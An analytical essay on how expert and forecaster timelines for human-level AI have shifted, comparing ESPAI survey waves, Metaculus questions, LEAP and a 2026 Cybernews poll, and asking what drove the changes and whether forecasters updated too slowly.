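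The drop between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it on the fixed-probabilities answers and found p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for full automation of labor. The form of the question doesn't explain the drop either. Fixed-years questions always produce later dates, yet respondents who answered them in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in 2022 for both question forms combined.

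The shift to a later date for full automation of labor between the 2016 and 2022 surveys is much less certain, because few people answered that question in either survey and forecasts of such distant dates change easily.

### How much of the change is just time passing

Portfolio reports that the wait until the year with a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. The wait would have shrunk by eight years even if the forecast date had stayed the same. The other 19 years of the drop came from respondents giving an earlier date.

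Before 2022, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shortened mostly because time passed. AI Impacts correctly wrote in 2022 that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, but six of those years had passed on the calendar. After 2022, most of the change came from earlier forecast dates. The wait fell by 14 years between the 2022 and 2023 waves and by another six by December 2024, while little more than a year passed each time.

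Forecasts also moved later in some cases. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% year for full automation of labor moved 28 years later. Only six years had passed, so the average respondent in 2022 thought full automation was further away than the 2016 respondents had.

A forecaster who learns nothing new except that HLMI has not yet arrived should move her 50% date slightly later. The 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. If a forecaster with those views reaches 2029 without seeing HLMI, she has to spread the lost 10% over later years. Her new 50% date is the year by which she originally gave HLMI a 55% chance (the lost 10% plus half of the remaining 90%), which is after 2060. A forecaster whose date stays the same has therefore seen a little evidence for earlier HLMI, and one whose date moves earlier has seen more than the size of the shift suggests.

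The waits for the two milestones shrank by similar proportions after 2022. Both fell by a little over a third by 2023. By December 2024, the wait for HLMI had fallen by another quarter and the wait for full automation of labor by another fifth. The 2023 drop was larger in years for full automation of labor (48) than for HLMI (13) because its wait was longer to begin with. Different people answer the two questions, so two groups independently showed about the same change.

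The date for a 10% chance of HLMI fits this pattern too. It moved only from 2029 to 2027, but that cut the wait from seven years to four. The small shifts in the dates for ESPAI's specific tasks, which moved one year earlier on average, also seem less puzzling when measured this way. If a task was eight years away in 2022 and its date moved one year earlier by 2023, the wait fell to about six years, a drop of about a quarter.

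### Did researchers change their minds, or did different people answer?

AI Impacts doesn't survey the same people in each wave, so the forecast dates could move even if no researcher changed their mind. The most obvious possible cause of such a shift is that the 2023 survey drew on a wider range of publication venues.

People who had published at the original two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, still made up 58% of the 2023 respondents, and Grace and colleagues found that they held "very similar opinions" to the full sample. A rough calculation also suggests that the newcomers did not produce the drop by themselves. If the 2022 respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 42% by 2047, and the NeurIPS and ICML group in 2023 still thought the same, everyone else would have had to average 61% for the overall average to reach 50%. A 19-point gap between the two groups would be hard to reconcile with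 the finding that opinions were very similar.

AI Impacts used the same six venues in 2023 and December 2024, so adding venues can't explain the move from 2047 to 2042. But the response rate has fallen with each recent wave, from 17% to 15% to 10%. If researchers who expect little from AI became less likely to respond, the average date would move earlier even if no one changed their forecast.

In 2022, 27% of the people who started the survey also didn't finish it, compared with 5% in 2023. It isn't clear in which direction this biases the comparison. If the 2022 dropouts were mostly sceptics who found the questions silly, the 2022 date was too early, and the true fall by 2023 was even larger.

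Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That is a good reason to doubt any single forecast date, but it matters less for how the dates moved between surveys. If the bias makes every survey's date ten years too early, the differences between the dates stay the same. Only a bias that changed between surveys could create a false trend, and ChatGPT might have caused such a change by attracting different people to the subject.

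Most of the drop in 2023 probably reflects a real change of opinion among the researchers who publish at these venues. It is less certain that the smaller move by December 2024 does. The simplest way to settle this would be to send the next survey to people who answered in 2022 or 2023 and compare each person's two answers.

### Metaculus since 2023

Metaculus also has forecasts made between and after the ESPAI waves. Grace and colleagues cite a median that moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, probably for the question on the "first general AI system". The table adds later forecasts for that question and for the easier one on "weakly general" AI.

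| Reading | First general AI system | Wait | Weakly general AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2039 | 16 years | – | – |
| 2025 | 2031 | 6 years | – | – |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 years | April 2027 | 20 months |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 years | – | – |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 years | August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | 4 years | September 2027 | 10 months |

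The expected wait for general AI on Metaculus fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, while ESPAI's expected wait for HLMI fell by only a quarter between October 2023 and December 2024. This is partly because the Metaculus question defines general AI by four tests, whereas HLMI covers every task. People who follow AI closely enough to keep a Metaculus forecast current may also react more strongly to each new model.

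ESPAI's 2022 respondents had also given later dates than several other forecasts from around that time. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters, and 2040 from a 2022 update by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky had given 2060. Some of these forecasts concern general AI and others "transformative" AI, which could change the economy without being general. Still, the average ESPAI forecast moved from 2060 to 2047, closer to the dates some specialists had already given.

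The Metaculus dates then stopped getting earlier. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the date for weakly general AI moved 16 months further into the future. This need not reflect a large loss of confidence, since 11 months had passed and the expected wait grew by only five. Forecasters who said "about two years from now" both times would have produced a similar change.

The forecast date for general AI followed a milder version of the same pattern. It reached June 2033 at one point, then returned to October 2032. In July 2026 the date was three months later than it had been in August 2025, but 11 months had passed, so the expected wait was about eight months shorter.

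Between July and late October 2026, Metaculus's median date moved about two years earlier for general AI and almost one year earlier for weakly general AI. Some forecasters seem to think that an existing system has already met the weaker criteria, which would help explain the change for weakly general AI. New models are the natural explanation for the change for general AI, but the median doesn't show why forecasts changed, and a shift in how people expect Metaculus to apply its criteria could also move the date.

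### Other readings from 2026

In spring 2026, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among LEAP's experts and 2047 among its superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, so the experts' unconditional date would be later.

LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2042 come from different respondents and definitions, so the later date doesn't show that experts became more cautious between December 2024 and 2026. Two medians from a single survey also can't show movement in either direction, but they do show how much the forecast depends on the group chosen. LEAP's experts and Metaculus users were 20 years apart in 2026, slightly more than ESPAI's HLMI date had moved since 2016.

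The news site Cybernews polled researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, much more recently than ESPAI did. The 103 respondents had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results.

| Does it exist, or when will it? | AGI | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists | 22.3% | 26.2% |
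| Within two years | 24.3% | 21.4% |
| Later | 19.4% in three to five years | 35% in three to 25 years |
| Never | 3.9% | 2.9% |

The remaining respondents presumably weren't sure or expected a later date. Almost half thought self-improving AI already existed or would exist within two years, much sooner than ESPAI's dates would suggest. However, the poll describes a system that contributes to making a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Someone who reads "contributes" loosely could say that coding assistants at AI companies already qualify. ESPAI's milestone is far more demanding because it covers an AI researcher's whole job.

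Accounts differ slightly on what the 26.2% said. Playtech reports that they believe this ability already exists, while Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that they consider it already possible. A researcher could easily think that a company could build such a system now without thinking that any has.

Other answers suggest that many respondents used loose definitions or answered quickly. About 6% said that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts in many fields, already exists. Sixty-six percent said that AGI exists or will within five years, while 52% said that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 people must have given both answers. Some of them may expect the breakthrough very soon, which would make their answers consistent, but that is a bold prediction.

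The sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 researchers at random, the true share who think self-improving AI exists could be from about 18% to 35%. Preprints counted as publications, so the standard for taking part was lower than ESPAI's. Europeans made up 43.7% of respondents and North Americans 21.4%, which matters if opinions differ by region as they do in ESPAI. Alliancy also notes that the results came during a tense debate, after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and spoke of fears that humanity might disappear before the end of the decade.

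The result can't show that researchers have changed their views, because there is no earlier Cybernews poll to compare it with. It does suggest that a noticeable minority think automated AI research has already begun, an answer that a survey that only allowed future dates would miss.

### What drove the moves?

The timing suggests that language models anyone could use caused the shift. The HLMI date barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 survey and the next one, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

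Changes in the forecasts for individual milestones give this explanation some support. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait for a machine-written *New York Times* bestseller fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, bringing the forecast date to about 2030. Chatbots write fluent prose, so they should have the largest effect on forecasts for tasks like this. The expected wait for publishable mathematics, which chatbots did badly in 2023, hardly changed.

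In the same months, though, two widely publicised letters about AI safety appeared and many governments took their first steps towards regulation, as Grace and colleagues mention. Researchers might have changed their forecasts more because the subject had become respectable, or because famous colleagues seemed worried, than because of anything they had seen a model do.

If alarm had been the main influence, respondents would probably have become more worried too. But the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% in 2023. Portfolio reports that worry rose later, with the median chance given on a related question, about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, rising from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. The HLMI date moved much less over that period. This counts mildly against the letters as the main cause, although a letter can persuade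 someone that powerful AI is near without persuading them that it is dangerous.

Researchers don't seem to have changed their forecasts because of faster progress in their own area. AI Impacts asks them whether progress in their area was faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% said the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. The 2016 respondents were the most likely to report acceleration, but they also expected HLMI to take the longest. A researcher could have seen steady progress in her own area and still changed her forecast after using ChatGPT.

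Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. People without a settled view are likely to rely on whatever impressive example comes to mind, and by October 2023 they all had the same example. That would explain why opinions shifted so quickly, but it also means the shift contains less new information than thousands of independent judgements would.

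The five-year move by December 2024 has no single obvious cause. One possible cause is progress in mathematics, where the models of 2023 had been weak. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Grace and colleagues point out that only three months earlier, the AI Index, an annual report on AI progress, still ranked AI below people in competition mathematics. Another is that AI companies were spending far more on computing power than before. The averages don't show how much each of these mattered.

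### Were forecasters too slow?

AI Impacts ended the title of its December 2024 results with "sooner than we thought". If researchers keep finding that AI is arriving sooner than they thought, they could account for that pattern by moving their current forecasts even earlier.

A forecaster who is confident that she will say 2037 next year should say 2037 now, because she already believes the evidence will justify it. More precisely, her current probability that HLMI arrives by 2047 should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely each piece is. Some news will raise her probability and some will lower it, but she shouldn't expect it to rise on average. If an outsider can predict a rise, she is updating too slowly.

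All three moves in the HLMI series were towards earlier dates, which is weak evidence of such a pattern. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone in the same direction a quarter of the time. The first move was also only one year, which is small enough to be noise. The date for full automation of labor moved later once and earlier twice. The two moves earlier add little evidence, because the same events probably caused the HLMI date to move earlier.

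A forecaster who updates correctly can also move in the same direction several times in a row. Suppose she gives HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 and thinks there is an 80% chance that current methods will keep improving over the next year. She will raise her forecast to 47% if they do and lower it to 12% if they stall. Her current forecast is consistent with these plans, because the probability-weighted average is 0.8 × 47% + 0.2 × 12%, or 40%. But four times out of five, her next move will be towards an earlier date. After two or three good years in a row, she would seem to be updating slowly, until a bad year undid most of the change.

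The principle also applies to one person's beliefs over time, but each ESPAI wave has different respondents. Young researchers who chose the field because ChatGPT impressed them could make the average forecast date earlier in every wave, even if all the researchers already in the field updated their forecasts perfectly.

ESPAI's narrower questions don't show the same drift. Of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. Compared with 2016, the newer dates were later for 15 of 18 tasks and earlier for three. Part of the shift since 2016 comes from the fitted curves, which give even tasks AI can already do a future date that moves later with each survey. But later respondents gave later dates for so many of the 2016 tasks that it is hard to argue that researchers have always been too cautious about everything.

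Metaculus forecasts don't show a steady drift either. The date for general AI fell from 2039 to 2031, moved later over the following year, and had fallen again by October 2026. A proper test would use Metaculus's full history to check, across many AI questions, whether a fall in one month makes a fall in the next more likely. That would suggest forecasters react too slowly to news, whereas if falls tend to reverse, they overreact.

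Forecasts whose dates have passed are better evidence than the direction of revisions, because they can be checked against what happened, not just compared with other forecasts. Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, and LEAP's experts underestimated it on hard programming problems three years later. Whether their long-range dates are also too late depends on how much of the remaining work resembles the tests. The people who revised their dates by 13 years in 2023 may have been reacting to the part of AI that improves fastest.
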